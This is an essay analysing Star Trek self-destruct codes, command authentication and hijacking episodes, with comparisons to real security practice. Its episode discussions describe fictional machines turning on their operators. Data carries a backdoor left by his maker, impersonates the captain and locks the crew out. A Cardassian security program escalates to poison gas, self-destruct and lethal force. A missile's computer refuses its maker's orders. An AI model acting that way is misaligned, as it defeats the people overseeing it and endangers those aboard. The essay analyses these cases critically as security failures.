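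Captain Janeway can destroy Voyager without another officer's agreement. One reader of the *Star Trek The Original Series Rewatch* recap complains about this, and about her using the same code more than once, because an antimatter-powered starship is more destructive than any nuclear warhead. The writers may not have thought much about it, but there is a case for letting her act alone. Voyager is stranded far from home, with nobody to replace a dead first officer. A rule that needs two particular people would stop working when one of them died, perhaps in the attack that made self-destruct necessary.

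In *Star Trek: First Contact* (1996), the Enterprise-E again requires three officers. Picard, the ship's doctor Beverly Crusher and Worf each give a name and a code, and Picard orders a silent countdown of fifteen minutes. Worf isn't assigned to the Enterprise, so the computer either accepts any officer of sufficient rank or has a record that he joined the crew for the battle. Data later cancels the countdown by himself.

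Kirk wanted Bele to hear every number of the countdown because he was bargaining. A silent countdown suits a captain who has stopped bargaining and wants to destroy the ship with the enemy still aboard.

The Stargazer's self-destruct takes a single code, 0-0-0-Destruct-0, which was the last step of the sequence Kirk used in the 2260s. On Kirk's ship, it worked only after three officers had given their own codes. More than a century later, Admiral Picard gives it alone, and the Stargazer's captain has no part in the decision. Memory Alpha suggests that this may be an emergency procedure for admirals.

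Some self-destruct systems need no order from an officer. On the space station Deep Space 9, a security program automatically starts a two-hour self-destruct countdown when it reaches its third level. Some Klingon ships of Kirk's era self-destruct when an intruder touches the controls and no crew member is able to give the order. On the ships of the animated comedy *Lower Decks*, anyone can apparently start the self-destruct from a console on the bridge.

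### The two-person rule

The Enterprise-D's self-destruct sequence follows what the military calls the two-person rule, which requires at least two authorized people to agree separately to a dangerous action. The best-known example is the launch of America's Minuteman nuclear missiles. When a launch order arrives, two officers check its code against a sealed card. The card is in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one. If they agree that the order is genuine, they turn two keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both.

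Two keys don't help if someone steals a warhead. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, which keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The first were simple locks in the firing system. Newer designs encrypt the warhead's firing data, so a thief who cuts around the lock still can't make the weapon explode properly.

A permissive action link also keeps a warhead's code from the soldiers who guard it, sometimes for years. Higher command releases the code only with an order to use the weapon. Kirk's officers hold every self-destruct code themselves and don't need Starfleet's approval. Requiring a code from Starfleet would prevent a rogue crew from destroying its ship, but it would be useless to a loyal crew months from home with a hijacker on the bridge.

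Missile officers check only that an order is genuine, but the computer asks Riker whether he concurs, so he can refuse if he thinks Picard is wrong. This is the closest any of these sequences comes to checking legitimacy, though the computer can't tell whether Riker agrees or is being forced at gunpoint. As Picard's subordinate, he may also find it hard to refuse.

The US president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, and carries a card of codes that prove his identity. In the 1970s Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, which a valid code couldn't prove. The Air Force discharged him in 1975.

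The US military screens people who work with nuclear weapons for medical and psychological problems, to reduce the risk of an unfit person handling them. On the Enterprise-D, the doctor's power to relieve an unfit captain serves the same purpose, if she notices the problem in time.

### What a second officer can and can't catch

Requiring both Picard and Riker to agree to a self-destruct guards against a problem that affects only one of them. If Picard loses his mind, Riker can refuse to concur. Someone who threatens Picard's family must also find a way to threaten Riker. An impostor with a perfect copy of Picard's voice still lacks Riker's palm print.

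Suppose each of two officers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being compromised on any given day. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both are compromised on the same day is 1 in 1,000,000. If one cause affects them both, the chance is still 1 in 1,000, and requiring the second officer's agreement adds no protection.

In *Star Trek*, a single cause often affects many officers at once. Holtz's list of times when something takes over the crew includes "The Naked Now" (1987), in which a contaminant makes everyone act drunk, and "The Game" (1991), in which an addictive electronic game controls its players' minds. In "Conundrum" (1992), the whole crew loses its memory and finds itself fighting a war. Riker would probably have sincerely agreed with Picard in all three episodes. Requiring more officers to agree would not help if the same cause affected all of them.

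Speaking codes in front of an enemy is another shared cause of failure, because a single listener can collect all three when Kirk, Spock and Scott recite theirs. The missile crews' safe avoids this because neither officer has to reveal a combination to the other. A palm print is also better here, since Bele would have learned nothing useful from watching Picard put his hand on a console.

### Counting the people an attacker needs

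To destroy a starship with its self-destruct sequence, an attacker has to impersonate or coerce every officer whose agreement the computer requires. Capturing the ship intact can take fewer victims, because he only has to keep the crew from gathering enough officers to start the sequence, for example by locking up one they can't do without. If the countdown has already begun, he can instead force someone to cancel it.

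The counts below assume that nobody takes over a missing captain's or first officer's role during the few minutes of a hijacking.

| Ship | To destroy it | To prevent the countdown | To force a cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Enterprise | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Enterprise-D | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Defiant | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Voyager | 1 | 1 | Probably 1 |
| Enterprise-E, without Omega | 3 | 1 | Not stated |
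| Enterprise-E, with Omega | 1 | 1 | Not stated |
| Stargazer | 1 | At least 1 | 1 |

The Enterprise-E's three-officer rule protects the ship much less than it seems to, because the captain can order the Omega sequence alone. An attacker who can imitate Picard's voice and knows one code doesn't need Crusher or Worf.

Requiring more officers to agree makes a ship harder to destroy but no harder to capture. On nearly every ship, a hijacker can prevent the countdown by removing one person. On Kirk's Enterprise that person is the captain, because another senior officer can stand in for Spock, as Chekov does for Scott in the 1984 film. On the Enterprise-D it can be either Picard or Riker.

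The cause is that the rules name particular people. Under what engineers call a threshold scheme, any *k* officers out of a group of *n* could start the countdown. An attacker would need *k* of them to destroy the ship, or would have to remove *n* − *k* + 1 to prevent the countdown. If any three of five senior officers were enough, the attacker would need three people for either purpose. That is as safe against misuse as Kirk's rule, but blocking it would take three removals instead of one. Such a scheme would also have let Voyager lose a first officer without relying on Janeway alone.

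### When the ship won't explode

A hijacker can prevent a ship's self-destruction by disabling the equipment, without overcoming any officer. Bele does this on his second attempt. Voyager's sequence fails when the secondary command processors are down, as in "Basics, Part I" (1996), and battle damage disables the Enterprise-E's system in *Star Trek: Nemesis* (2002). In "Brothers" (1990), Picard tries and fails to destroy the Enterprise-D after Data has locked him out of the command functions. In a 2019 episode of *Discovery*, two officers authorize their ship's destruction with handprints and the crew moves to the Enterprise, but alien data stored in Discovery's computer blocks the order.

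So a crew has to use self-destruct before the hijacker reaches the computer, when it is hardest to justify. The Enterprise-D has about a thousand people aboard, including children. One reader of the recap objects that hijackers take Kirk's Enterprise all the time and he doesn't usually try to blow everybody up. The objection is fair, since Bele never says he means to kill the crew. Destroying the ship would also end Kirk's mission to the infected planet, which he says will save millions of lives.

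Whether a self-destruct threat works also depends on what the hijacker wants. In "Where Silence Has Lease" (1988), a being called Nagilum traps the Enterprise-D to see the many ways humans die. Picard starts the self-destruct sequence, which would keep Nagilum from choosing how the crew dies. But the explosion would still show Nagilum one more way to die, so Picard can't frighten him as Kirk frightened Bele.

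### Picard's password

In *First Contact*, Picard's part of the self-destruct sequence is "Picard 4-7 Alpha Tango". He uses the same code in the first episode of the third season of *Star Trek: Picard* (2023) to begin decrypting a message from Crusher. According to Gizmodo's *Jean-Luc Picard Really Needs to Change His Password*, 28 years pass in the story between the two uses.

Gizmodo mainly objects to the code's age, noting that people today change their passwords every few months. Security specialists have largely stopped recommending such regular changes, because people who must change passwords often tend to choose weak ones. They recommend a change when a password may have leaked. By that standard, Picard should have replaced his code the day after he said it aloud on a ship full of invaders.

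Using the same code to help destroy a starship and to open private mail is worse, because anyone who overhears Picard opening a message learns part of a destruct sequence. Picard has had other codes, including "Picard-Delta-5" in 2369, and could have kept a separate one for his correspondence. Gizmodo acknowledges that by 2023 the old code may do little more than open his messages, though he is still an admiral.

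Gizmodo also offers a kinder explanation. Crusher sends the message to Picard's old communicator badge, so she may have deliberately chosen an old code that only he would remember. She would know it, because she gave her own code immediately after his in the Enterprise-E's self-destruct sequence. But Worf gave the third code, so he could have opened the message too.

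## 1988 to 1993: hijacking the Enterprise-D

A single officer can steal the Enterprise-D, although destroying it takes two. In the fan transcript of the *Next Generation* episode "11001001" (1988) in ChrisLundquist's *tng json*, Picard tells Riker that self-destruct is the only decision about operating the ship on which the two of them must agree. One officer can therefore give any other order, including one that locks the rest of the crew out of the controls.

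Hijackers take over the ship in five episodes from these years. Some make the computer misidentify who is speaking, while others mislead the crew about what is happening so that authorized officers give the wrong orders.

| Episode | Who takes the ship | Method | Who is deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| "11001001" (1988) | The Bynars, visiting technicians | A false emergency that empties the ship | The crew, by way of the computer |
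| "Brothers" (1990) | Data, under someone else's control | Picard's voice | The crew, then the computer |
| "Conundrum" (1992) | An alien posing as the first officer | Erased memories and false records | The crew and the computer |
| "Rascals" (1992) | Ferengi raiders | Armed boarding | The raiders |
| "Ship in a Bottle" (1993) | Moriarty, a character from a simulation | A copy of the Enterprise | Picard |

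A stricter voice check might have stopped Data, but it would not have stopped the Bynars, who had permission to work on the computer, or Moriarty, who got a valid code from Picard himself.

### Data locks everyone else out

In "Brothers", which aired on October 8, 1990, the Enterprise-D is rushing a sick boy, Willie Potts, to Starbase 416. Data, the ship's second officer, stops mid-sentence and heads for the bridge. The *Star Trek* recaps by DeCandido and on TV Tropes describe what he does next.

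1. He changes course. Riker asks who set the new one, and Wesley Crusher, the doctor's teenage son, can only say that it wasn't him.
2. He cuts off the bridge's life support, which forces everyone to leave. He lets Picard think he is leaving too, but stays behind, since an android doesn't need to breathe.
3. He raises force fields around the bridge before anyone can return.
4. Speaking in Picard's voice, he tells the computer to isolate the command functions and to accept orders and inquiries about them only from the bridge.
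5. He sets a code of 52 characters to protect this arrangement.
6. When the ship reaches the planet he wants, he walks to the transporter room behind a series of force fields that move along with him, and beams down.

Data clears the bridge without a fight by cutting off the air, then takes over the computer. Picard and Riker have started asking him what is going on, but they have to drop the question and leave.

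Data needs Picard's voice because his own rank doesn't let him confine command functions to one place. Engineers call this privilege escalation, in which an attacker with limited permissions gains those of someone more powerful. A listener to the *Star Trek* podcast Mission Log objects that if only the captain can give this order, Riker or Data couldn't give it if Picard died in a disaster. The complaint is fair, but letting more officers give the order would also have let Data do so without impersonating anyone.

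### Why every counter-move fails

Picard and his officers gather in engineering and try to get the ship back.

| What the crew tries | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Talking to Data | He doesn't respond, and the bridge is losing its air |
| Separating the ship into two parts | Data countermands the order in Picard's voice |
| Giving orders from engineering | The computer now takes them only from the bridge |
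| Breaking through to the bridge | Force fields block Riker and the security chief, Worf |
| Disabling the equipment that beams people from one part of the ship to another | Data walks to the transporter room and turns it back on |
| Sending security teams to stop him on the way | The force fields move with him |

The Enterprise-D can split into a saucer, which has the main bridge, and a rear section, which has engineering and the faster-than-light engines. Separating them would have left Data on his locked bridge without those engines. But the separation order is a command function, so the plan depended on the controls he was taking over.

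Transporter chief Miles O'Brien gets further because he works on the equipment by hand. Data can't cancel that with a voice command, so he has to leave the bridge and cross the ship on foot. According to TrekCore's *Episode Synopsis*, he gets past three security teams on the way.

The lockout blocks the crew's questions to the computer as well as its orders, so the crew can't even ask for the ship's speed, which it needs to plan a response. DeCandido enjoys Riker's irritation at having to look out of a window to see that the ship has slowed down.

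La Forge and O'Brien finally succeed with another forgery, making the transporter treat anyone who uses it as Data. Riker, Worf and La Forge then beam down after him.

As with Spock's forged orders in "The Menagerie", the computer obeys one false instruction from the captain and then ignores all the true ones.

### Should the computer have caught the voice?

DeCandido thinks the computer's voice recognition must be poor, because it should be able to tell a living throat from a machine. One of his readers replies that the computer gets its information from a microphone, and that sound waves are the same whatever makes them. Another reader asks the better question of why Starfleet uses voices for security if a 24th-century computer can't tell the difference.

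Some evidence supports DeCandido's side. In "A Taste of Armageddon" (1967), set about a century earlier, Kirk's crew catches a machine on the planet Eminar VII imitating his voice. Apparently, either detection had got worse by Data's time or imitation had got better. Better imitation seems more likely in Data's case, since his maker went to great trouble to make him resemble a human. A voice check that catches most imitations can still fail against Data, who was the officer best equipped to study the captain's voice and had years to do so at close range.

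Data's successful imitation also means that Picard can no longer prove his identity by voice, because the computer can't tell the two apart. Data already has access at this point, so he uses the code to keep Picard out.

### Fifty-two characters

Security engineers measure the strength of a code in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities an attacker has to try. A code with *n* characters, each chosen at random from *A* symbols, has *Aⁿ* possibilities, or *n* × log₂ *A* bits.

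Data's code has 52 characters, each one of 36 digits and letters. At about 5.17 bits per character, that comes to about 269 bits, the figure that Doux Reviews (2016) also gives. There are roughly 8.5 × 10⁸⁰ possible codes, close to the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The reviewer bets that the Enterprise's computer could have cracked the code in time if Data hadn't locked most of its functions. It couldn't have done so by guessing, since a machine that tried 10³⁰ codes every second would still need about 3 × 10⁴³ years to try them all.

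The 269-bit figure holds only if the characters are random, and they don't look random. In the version on Memory Alpha, 49 of the 52 are digits and only three are letters (Charlie, Tango and Victor). The digit 7 comes up fifteen times, 0 and 5 never do, and the run 7-3-2 appears three times. The code reads as if someone typed it to sound impressive. For an attacker who knew in advance that it had 49 digits and three letters, the figure would drop to about 191 bits, and the strong preference for 7 lowers it further. The same imaginary machine would still need around 10²⁰ years.

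The details of the code are inconsistent. DeCandido counts 54 words in it, and TrekCore's *Episode Behind the Scenes* points out that the code on the computer's screen doesn't match the one Data speaks. The mismatch is a production error. If the computer had stored the wrong code, Data would have locked himself out, but he restores the command functions without trouble at the end.

The hijacker's code is the strongest in the series. According to TV Tropes' *YMMV / Star Trek*, it has become a running joke, especially among computer security specialists, as the ultimate secure password.

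Picard's own codes are much shorter. The table shows how many codes are possible for someone who knows the officer's name and the format, using the 24 letters of the Greek alphabet.

| Code | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Riker-Omega-3 | 240 | 7.9 |
| Tuvok-Pi-Alpha | 576 | 9.2 |
| Jellico-Alpha-3-1 | 2,400 | 11.2 |
| A four-digit bank PIN | 10,000 | 13.3 |
| Janeway-Pi-1-1-0 | 24,000 | 14.6 |
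| Picard-Epsilon-7-9-3 | 24,000 | 14.6 |
| Data's code, if random | 8.5 × 10⁸⁰ | 269 |

At one guess per second, an attacker would try all 24,000 of Picard's possible codes in 6 hours and 40 minutes. If the computer stopped accepting guesses after three wrong ones, the attacker's chance of success would be 1 in 8,000.

### Are the short codes worthless?

*How do Star Trek command codes secure anything?*, a question and answer on a science fiction blog, sets out both sides of a long-running dispute. The questioner calls the codes "seemingly-worthless" because they are short (a PIN is stronger than Janeway's 1-1-0) and because officers say them aloud, so anyone nearby learns them on first use.

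The complaint that the codes are too short is right about Tuvok's, whose two Greek letters are much weaker than a PIN, but Janeway's code is stronger than a PIN if the attacker also has to guess the Greek letter. The complaint about speaking codes aloud is stronger. A longer code only partly answers it, because a human captain would have as much trouble remembering 52 characters as a human eavesdropper would.

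The reply on the same page is that a code is one check among several. The computer can also use the speaker's voice, badge and location, and sometimes a hand print or a second officer's agreement. The code is the only check that depends on what the speaker knows, so a clone with Picard's voice and hands would still have to learn it. It can be short because the computer may allow few wrong guesses, and because officers would be reluctant to change a long one often. On this view, Data chose a long code because he had to overcome all the captain's other ways of proving his identity.

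This is a good description of how the computer ought to work, because a weak check is worth having if an attacker must also pass others that fail for different reasons. But in "Brothers" the computer hands over control of the ship on Picard's voice alone. It asks for a code only so that Data can set a new one.

The length of Picard's code therefore makes no difference. If he had chosen 52 random characters that morning, Data would have taken the ship just as easily, because the computer never required them. Gizmodo cites the episode as a reason for officers to change their codes, but a new code wouldn't have helped either. Long codes protect against guessing, which an insider seldom needs to do. Even if the computer had required Picard's code, Data works beside him on the bridge and has an android's memory, so he would have needed to hear it only once.

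### One captain in two places

Fans often object that the computer could have checked where Picard was. The ship tracks everyone by badge, and he was in engineering when the orders in his voice came from the bridge. The answer in the command-codes dispute adds that, according to "The Drumhead" (1991), a badge also identifies who is using a console, so the computer can log the name. If that was already true in 1990, Riker could have found out who changed the course by asking the computer.

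Defenders of the computer reply that a badge can break or be stolen, and that a captain who has lost his badge in a fight especially needs to command the ship. They add that Data may have switched off any badge check, since he can do almost anything with the computer. The first reply is sound but limited. The second is possible, but it would excuse any failure by the computer.

Neither reply deals with a simpler method that ignores badges. Data has just told the computer to accept orders only from the bridge, and it complies, so it must be able to detect where an order comes from. Picard had ordered it from engineering to separate the ship, and an order to stop then came from the bridge in Picard's voice, sooner than anyone could have crossed the ship. Banks and e-mail services look for the same pattern, called impossible travel, when one customer logs in from two distant cities within minutes.

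The computer couldn't tell from the conflict which Picard was real, but it would be a good time to ask both of them for a code or ask Riker for his agreement. However, an enemy with a recording of Picard could exploit this check by creating a conflict on purpose, leaving the ship without a captain during a battle. A reasonable compromise would be to keep obeying ordinary orders from both places while refusing any that takes control away from the rest of the crew. Data could have changed course under that rule, but he couldn't have locked Picard out.

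### The hijacker has no plan of his own

Data doesn't know that he is stealing the ship. His maker, Noonian Soong, whom everyone believes dead, has summoned him with a homing signal he built into Data years earlier. Data regains awareness on the planet and remembers nothing since the lift to the bridge. According to TrekCore, he asks to contact the Enterprise, but Soong ignores him.

Soong summons Data because he wants to see his son again and give him a chip that will let him feel emotions. His signal supplies only the destination, and Data uses his own knowledge of the ship to take it. Soong hasn't chosen the Enterprise or planned any part of the hijacking, and one of DeCandido's readers argues that Soong had no way to know Data would commandeer a starship. The signal is so crude that it also summons Data's malicious brother, Lore, whom Soong thought was out of action.

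Organizations guarding against insiders look for motives such as debt, resentment or divided loyalty. Data has no such motive, and he would pass any interview because he would sincerely deny having a plan. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system left by its maker. Data's maker left one in him, and it gives access to the ship through him.

DeCandido is appalled that Data faces no consequences, and says no real service would keep him as third in command. His readers are divided. One points out that Data won the right to be treated as a person in "The Measure of a Man" (1989), and says a human officer who stole a ship would at least lose his post and have a thorough psychological evaluation. Others answer that Data is the victim, and that aliens regularly take control of human officers without ending their careers.

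Both sides have a point because blame and access are separate matters. Data did nothing wrong, but nobody aboard can show that Soong hid only one command in him. Reducing Data's access to the computer, as another reader suggests, would have changed very little, since he took the ship with Picard's permissions rather than his own. Requiring a second officer to approve a lockout would have protected the ship from Data, and from anyone an alien took over, without punishing him.

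### An alarm that empties the ship

In "11001001", the Bynars board the ship under their own identity at Starbase 74, where they have two days to upgrade the computer. The base's commander vouches for them. Riker finds four of them on the bridge when he expected two, and isn't sure he believes their explanation. He leaves Wesley to watch them and goes for a walk.

When the lights go out in one corridor, the computer tells Riker that it is closing unoccupied sections to make room for the upgrade. He accepts this, as Kirk accepted a similar explanation from the M-5's designer when that machine began shutting down decks. Riker goes to the holodeck, a room that simulates places and people. Another pair of Bynars has just improved it. He asks for a jazz club and meets a woman called Minuet, who fascinates him. Picard comes looking for him and stays too.

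Meanwhile, Wesley notices a problem with the magnetic field that holds the ship's antimatter. Data and La Forge find it collapsing, and nothing La Forge tries works. The computer predicts an explosion in 4 minutes and 18 seconds. Data calls Picard and gets no answer, so he orders everyone off the ship on the captain's behalf. He also has Wesley set the ship to leave the dock by itself and fly away from any inhabited planet. Wesley asks whether they should wait for the captain's approval, and Data says there is no time.

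Before leaving, Data asks the computer where Picard and Riker are, and it answers that all decks are empty. He and La Forge beam to the base with seconds to spare, and the field recovers. The Bynars now have an empty starship, which is already leaving the dock because an officer with full authority ordered it to.

Data's choice is hard to fault, because leaving over a false alarm would mean a few lost hours for the crew, while staying through a real one would kill everyone aboard and perhaps everyone on the base. Anyone who can fake a serious enough alarm can therefore count on a responsible officer to act on it.

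La Forge tried to confirm the danger by rechecking every circuit, and he concluded that the computer wasn't misreading anything. But he was relying on equipment that the Bynars had spent the day rebuilding. It is unclear from the transcript whether they faked the readings or really weakened the field. The base could have checked for faked readings by measuring the field itself from the start, since it announces that the field is recovering moments after Data arrives there. La Forge might also have asked the computer to find someone standing beside him, because an answer of "all decks empty" would have been obviously false.

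Picard and Riker discover the theft when Picard opens the holodeck door and hears the alarm. The computer now tells him that everyone except the two of them has left, so the Bynars had falsified its earlier answer only for as long as they needed to. It denies them access to the bridge. They start the self-destruct sequence, beam to the bridge, and find the Bynars unconscious and dying.

A star near the Bynars' home planet was about to explode, and the resulting pulse would wipe the central computer their whole people depended on. They needed somewhere to store its contents, and the Enterprise had the only mobile computer big enough. They kept Riker aboard so that someone could copy everything back if they collapsed.

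This plan has a flaw. Riker can't open the stored file, even with the right name, until Picard takes a second console and they work together, because Bynars do everything in pairs. But Minuet tells them that Picard's presence was a lucky accident. If he had gone to his cabin with a novel, as he intended, Riker would have been alone with a file that takes two people to open. Riker also couldn't have started the self-destruct sequence, which nearly destroyed the ship and the Bynars' civilization.

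Picard asks the Bynars why they didn't request help, and they answer that he might have said no. Riker thinks Picard would very likely have said yes, and he is probably right, but the Bynars may not have wanted to risk their planet on the answer. They had legitimate credentials throughout and a cause that Picard would have supported, and lacked only his consent.

### A first officer nobody remembers

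In "Conundrum", an alien ship scans the Enterprise-D, and everyone aboard forgets who they are but keeps the skills to fly the ship. They learn their names and posts from the crew list in the computer, which also lists a man called Kieran MacDuff as first officer, above Riker. According to the mission orders, the Federation is at war with the Lysians, and the Enterprise must destroy their headquarters without contacting Starfleet on the way.

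Every identity check compares a person with a record. MacDuff passes without copying a voice or stealing a code because his people have altered the records, and the only witnesses who could contradict them have lost their memories. The ban on contacting Starfleet keeps the crew from checking the records there, much as Spock's forged orders stopped Lieutenant Hansen from calling the starbase.

MacDuff can't erase the crew's ability to judge their orders. The Enterprise easily destroys a Lysian warship, then finds that the Lysian headquarters has thousands of people inside and defences that pose little threat to the ship. Picard can't see how such an enemy could endanger the Federation, or why defeating it would take a surprise attack. He has no evidence that the orders are false, but he refuses to kill that many people based only on a file. MacDuff tries to take command and have Worf fire.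 When Worf doesn't, MacDuff tries to fire the weapons himself, and Riker and Worf shoot him. He is an alien whose people are at war with the Lysians, and he wanted to use the Enterprise to win.

The scene is the clearest case in these years of someone judging an order's legitimacy by its content. Picard can't check who sent the orders, so he asks whether the Starfleet they describe would need to carry them out. Officers who have forgotten everything about the Federation can still ask that question. The test also works when a single cause has disabled everyone at once, whereas a rule requiring two officers to agree would fail.

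The crew's judgment catches only orders that look wrong. They had already killed everyone on a Lysian warship under the same false instructions, because firing on an enemy warship seems normal in a war. Picard would also have had much less reason to hesitate if the Lysians had been as strong as the Enterprise.

### Riker hands over the wrong computer

The Ferengi in "Rascals" use force rather than deception. They attack in old Klingon warships, board the Enterprise-D and capture the adults. Riker locks the computer before they can use it, and their leader threatens to kill people unless he unlocks it.

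A transporter accident has recently turned Picard and three others into children. Picard has the body of a boy of about twelve but keeps all his memories. In "Brothers", Data could imitate Picard's voice, but here Picard himself no longer has that voice, so a computer that relied on a voiceprint would presumably refuse him. Even his own officers had found it hard to take orders from him, so he had left Riker in command.

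The raiders put the children in a schoolroom and pay little attention to them. Picard pretends to be Riker's son so he can speak with him, and makes him understand that the schoolroom needs a working computer. Riker then appears to give in to the Ferengi. He confuses the raider guarding him with a lecture about the ship's computer, full of meaningless technical terms, while he unlocks little more than the schoolroom's terminals. The children use the terminals to capture the raiders and retake the ship.

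An officer under threat can fake compliance if the attacker has no way to check it. The Ferengi don't understand the computer well enough to know what Riker has unlocked. Some burglar alarms rely on the same kind of deception, with a duress code that switches the alarm off as usual but silently calls the police. A Starfleet command code that looked normal and quietly limited its user would have been useful on many occasions, but Riker has to improvise one.

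His trick would fail against Data, who would notice at once, or against any raider with a competent engineer. It also depends on the Ferengi underestimating children, as *Star Trek* villains generally do.

### Picard gives his code to the wrong computer

Professor Moriarty, the enemy of Sherlock Holmes, first appears on the Enterprise-D in "Elementary, Dear Data" (1988). La Forge asks the holodeck for an opponent who can defeat Data, but means one who can defeat Holmes. The computer follows the request literally and produces a character who knows he is a simulation. In "Ship in a Bottle" Moriarty returns and seems to walk out of the holodeck into the ship, which should be impossible. He wants the woman he loves to be able to leave too.

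In fact, nobody has left the holodeck. Moriarty has surrounded Picard, Data and the engineer Reginald Barclay with a simulated Enterprise, complete with its crew and computer. Picard speaks his command code, Picard-Epsilon-7-9-3, to what he thinks is the ship's computer, and Moriarty uses the code to take control of the real ship.

Picard passes every test that fans have proposed: the voice is his, the code is correct, he is wearing his badge, and he means what he says. Asking him for more proof of identity would only have given Moriarty more to use, because Picard has no way to check that he is speaking to the real computer.

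Phishing relies on the same imbalance when fraudsters copy a bank's website. A partial remedy is for the computer to authenticate itself first, for instance with a phrase that only it and Picard know, but Moriarty could get around this by passing Picard's request to the real computer and repeating its answer. The location of the order is harder to fake. The real computer should have flagged a captain's code that came from inside a holodeck running a program about Moriarty. A rule against accepting command codes from holodecks would cause Starfleet little inconvenience.

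Data discovers the deception because the simulated La Forge uses the wrong hand. Picard then uses the same trick on Moriarty. Inside Moriarty's simulation he sets up another one, in which the crew appears to find a way to beam Moriarty and his companion into the real world. The two depart in what they believe is a real shuttle, and Moriarty gives up control of the ship. His code, according to Memory Alpha, is Moriarty-Alpha-2-4-1-5-9. It has five digits to Picard's three, which makes it a hundred times harder to guess. Like Picard, Moriarty says his code aloud to a simulated ship.

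## 1994 to 2001: computers that demand proof

The Enterprise-D's computer gave Data control of the ship because it accepted his imitation of Picard's voice as genuine. Engineers call this error a false acceptance. A check that rejects an authorized person makes the opposite error, a false refusal. In several stories in *Deep Space Nine* (1993–1999) and *Voyager* (1995–2001), machines and crews apply stricter checks than Picard's computer did, and much of the danger comes from false refusals.

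### A station that expects its old owners

Deep Space 9 is a space station that the Cardassians built while they occupied the planet Bajor. They called it Terok Nor and made Bajorans process ore there. Since they left, Benjamin Sisko of Starfleet has run the station for Bajor, with the Bajoran Major Kira Nerys as his second in command.

In "Civil Defense" (1994), O'Brien and Jake, Sisko's son, are clearing old Cardassian files out of a computer in the ore-processing area. According to TrekCore, one unnamed file won't delete, so O'Brien goes to copy it to the main computer to study later. The computer reports an unauthorized entry and asks for an access code. It rejects O'Brien's code, and when he tries to shut the program down, it locks him in with Jake and Sisko and announces a workers' revolt. A recording of Gul Dukat, the station's former Cardassian commander, gives the "workers" eight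 minutes to surrender.

The crew's attempts to escape or regain control make the program more aggressive.

| What the crew does | What the program reports | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien enters his own code | A revolt in one room | Locks the doors and prepares to release poison gas |
| Sisko, O'Brien and Jake escape through a pipe | Workers on the loose | Seals doors throughout the station |
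| The science officer, Jadzia Dax, tries to regain control from the command centre | A security breach there | Threatens to gas the living quarters in five minutes |
| Kira destroys the life support system to stop the gas | Rebels in control of the station | Starts a two-hour self-destruct countdown |
| Garak impersonates Dukat | Unauthorized use of a command code | Fires a weapon at everyone in the room who isn't Cardassian |

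The program correctly detects that O'Brien has no valid Cardassian code, but it still treats the Cardassians as the station's rightful owners. When Picard handed his ship to Jellico, he informed the computer. The Cardassians never gave the new crew their emergency codes, and nobody updated the program to show that they had left. Real rebels would also enter a bad code, break out of a locked room and wreck the life support, so anything useful the crew does looks like a revolt.

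Sisko pretends to surrender, and the recording replies that Cardassian security will come to take the prisoners into custody. No Cardassian guards are left on the station, so no one comes, and the program soon threatens gas again.

Meanwhile, some people can still use their old codes after losing their authority. Odo, the security chief, did the same job for the Cardassians, and his codes still work up to clearance level 6. Quark, who runs the bar, believes he has access up to level 7 and offers to arrange the same for Odo. Garak is an exile whom Dukat hates, but his code (Garak-1-3-5-9, according to Memory Alpha) still opens the force fields for him alone. He remarks that a Bajoran station is the only place left that recognizes it.

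Security engineers call the cancelling of old permissions "revocation". People tend to skip this dull work because a code that nobody is using causes no trouble. After more than two years on the station, Sisko's crew still hasn't cleared the Cardassian software out of every room, and O'Brien is only getting round to the ore-processing area when the program starts.

### An impostor with good intentions

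Garak can use any terminal, but only to view information, so Dax suggests altering his code to match Dukat's. Kira disconnects the sensors that the computer would normally use to confirm Dukat's identity from his DNA. But the computer repeatedly challenges Garak to prove his identity, then reports the misuse of a command code and brings out a weapon, which kills a crew member.

According to Memory Alpha, senior Cardassian officers can attach extra identity checks to their own codes, and Dukat had added several. Many fans wanted the Enterprise-D to have this sort of layered defence. Disabling the DNA scan doesn't help Garak, because the program doesn't count a missing check as a pass.

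However, Garak is trying to save about two thousand people, so the program does more harm by stopping him than it would have by letting him through. It catches a skilled impostor, which the Enterprise-D's computer failed to do, but it responds to a single failed login with lethal force. A bank machine that keeps a customer's card after three wrong PINs causes only a nuisance if it has misjudged the customer, while a mistake by this program can kill people.

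### The commander's codes fail too

Dukat then receives a distress call from his own recording and beams in. The weapon does not fire at him. He can stop everything with his command code, but first he wants Kira to accept a permanent Cardassian garrison. According to DeCandido's *Star Trek* recap, he turns off the weapon as a sign of good faith. Kira says she would rather destroy the station, and Dukat decides to wait on his ship until she is more frightened.

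Dukat's ship can't beam him out. A recording plays in which his superior, Legate Kell, accuses him of trying to abandon his post during the self-destruct countdown. Kell has cancelled Dukat's access codes and removed every way of stopping the explosion. Dukat tries an override anyway, with clearance level 9 and the code Dukat-5-1-1-6-Green, and nothing happens.

Kell meant his rule for a commander who runs away and leaves his station to rebels. But Dukat hasn't commanded the station for years, he came to it from his own ship a short time earlier, and there is no revolt. The rule treats beaming out during a countdown as proof of cowardice whatever the circumstances.

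A superior needs some way to take away a commander's authority, but Kell's method is dangerous because it works automatically and gives the authority to nobody else. He could have had the computer pass control to another Cardassian officer, but instead he took it from the last person who could use it. Keeping the rule secret made matters worse, because Dukat would have behaved differently if he had known about it.

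Now that Dukat is trapped, he helps Dax overload the power supply to bring down most of the force fields. Nobody gives the program the proof it requires, but Sisko reaches the reactor controls in time to channel the explosion into the station's shields.

### A missile that doesn't believe its maker

In *Voyager*'s "Dreadnought" (1996), a missile's computer recognizes the person giving it an order but refuses to obey. B'Elanna Torres, Voyager's chief engineer, once belonged to the Maquis, rebels who fought the Cardassians despite the Federation's peace treaty with them. She captured a Cardassian missile that had failed to explode, spent weeks reprogramming it, gave it her own voice and sent it to attack a Cardassian base. It disappeared on the way. Voyager, which an alien has dragged 70,000 light-years from home to the Delta Quadrant, finds the missile there. According to Reactor, it has mistaken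 an inhabited planet, Rakosa V, for its target because the two are similar. The Rakosans expect two million deaths.

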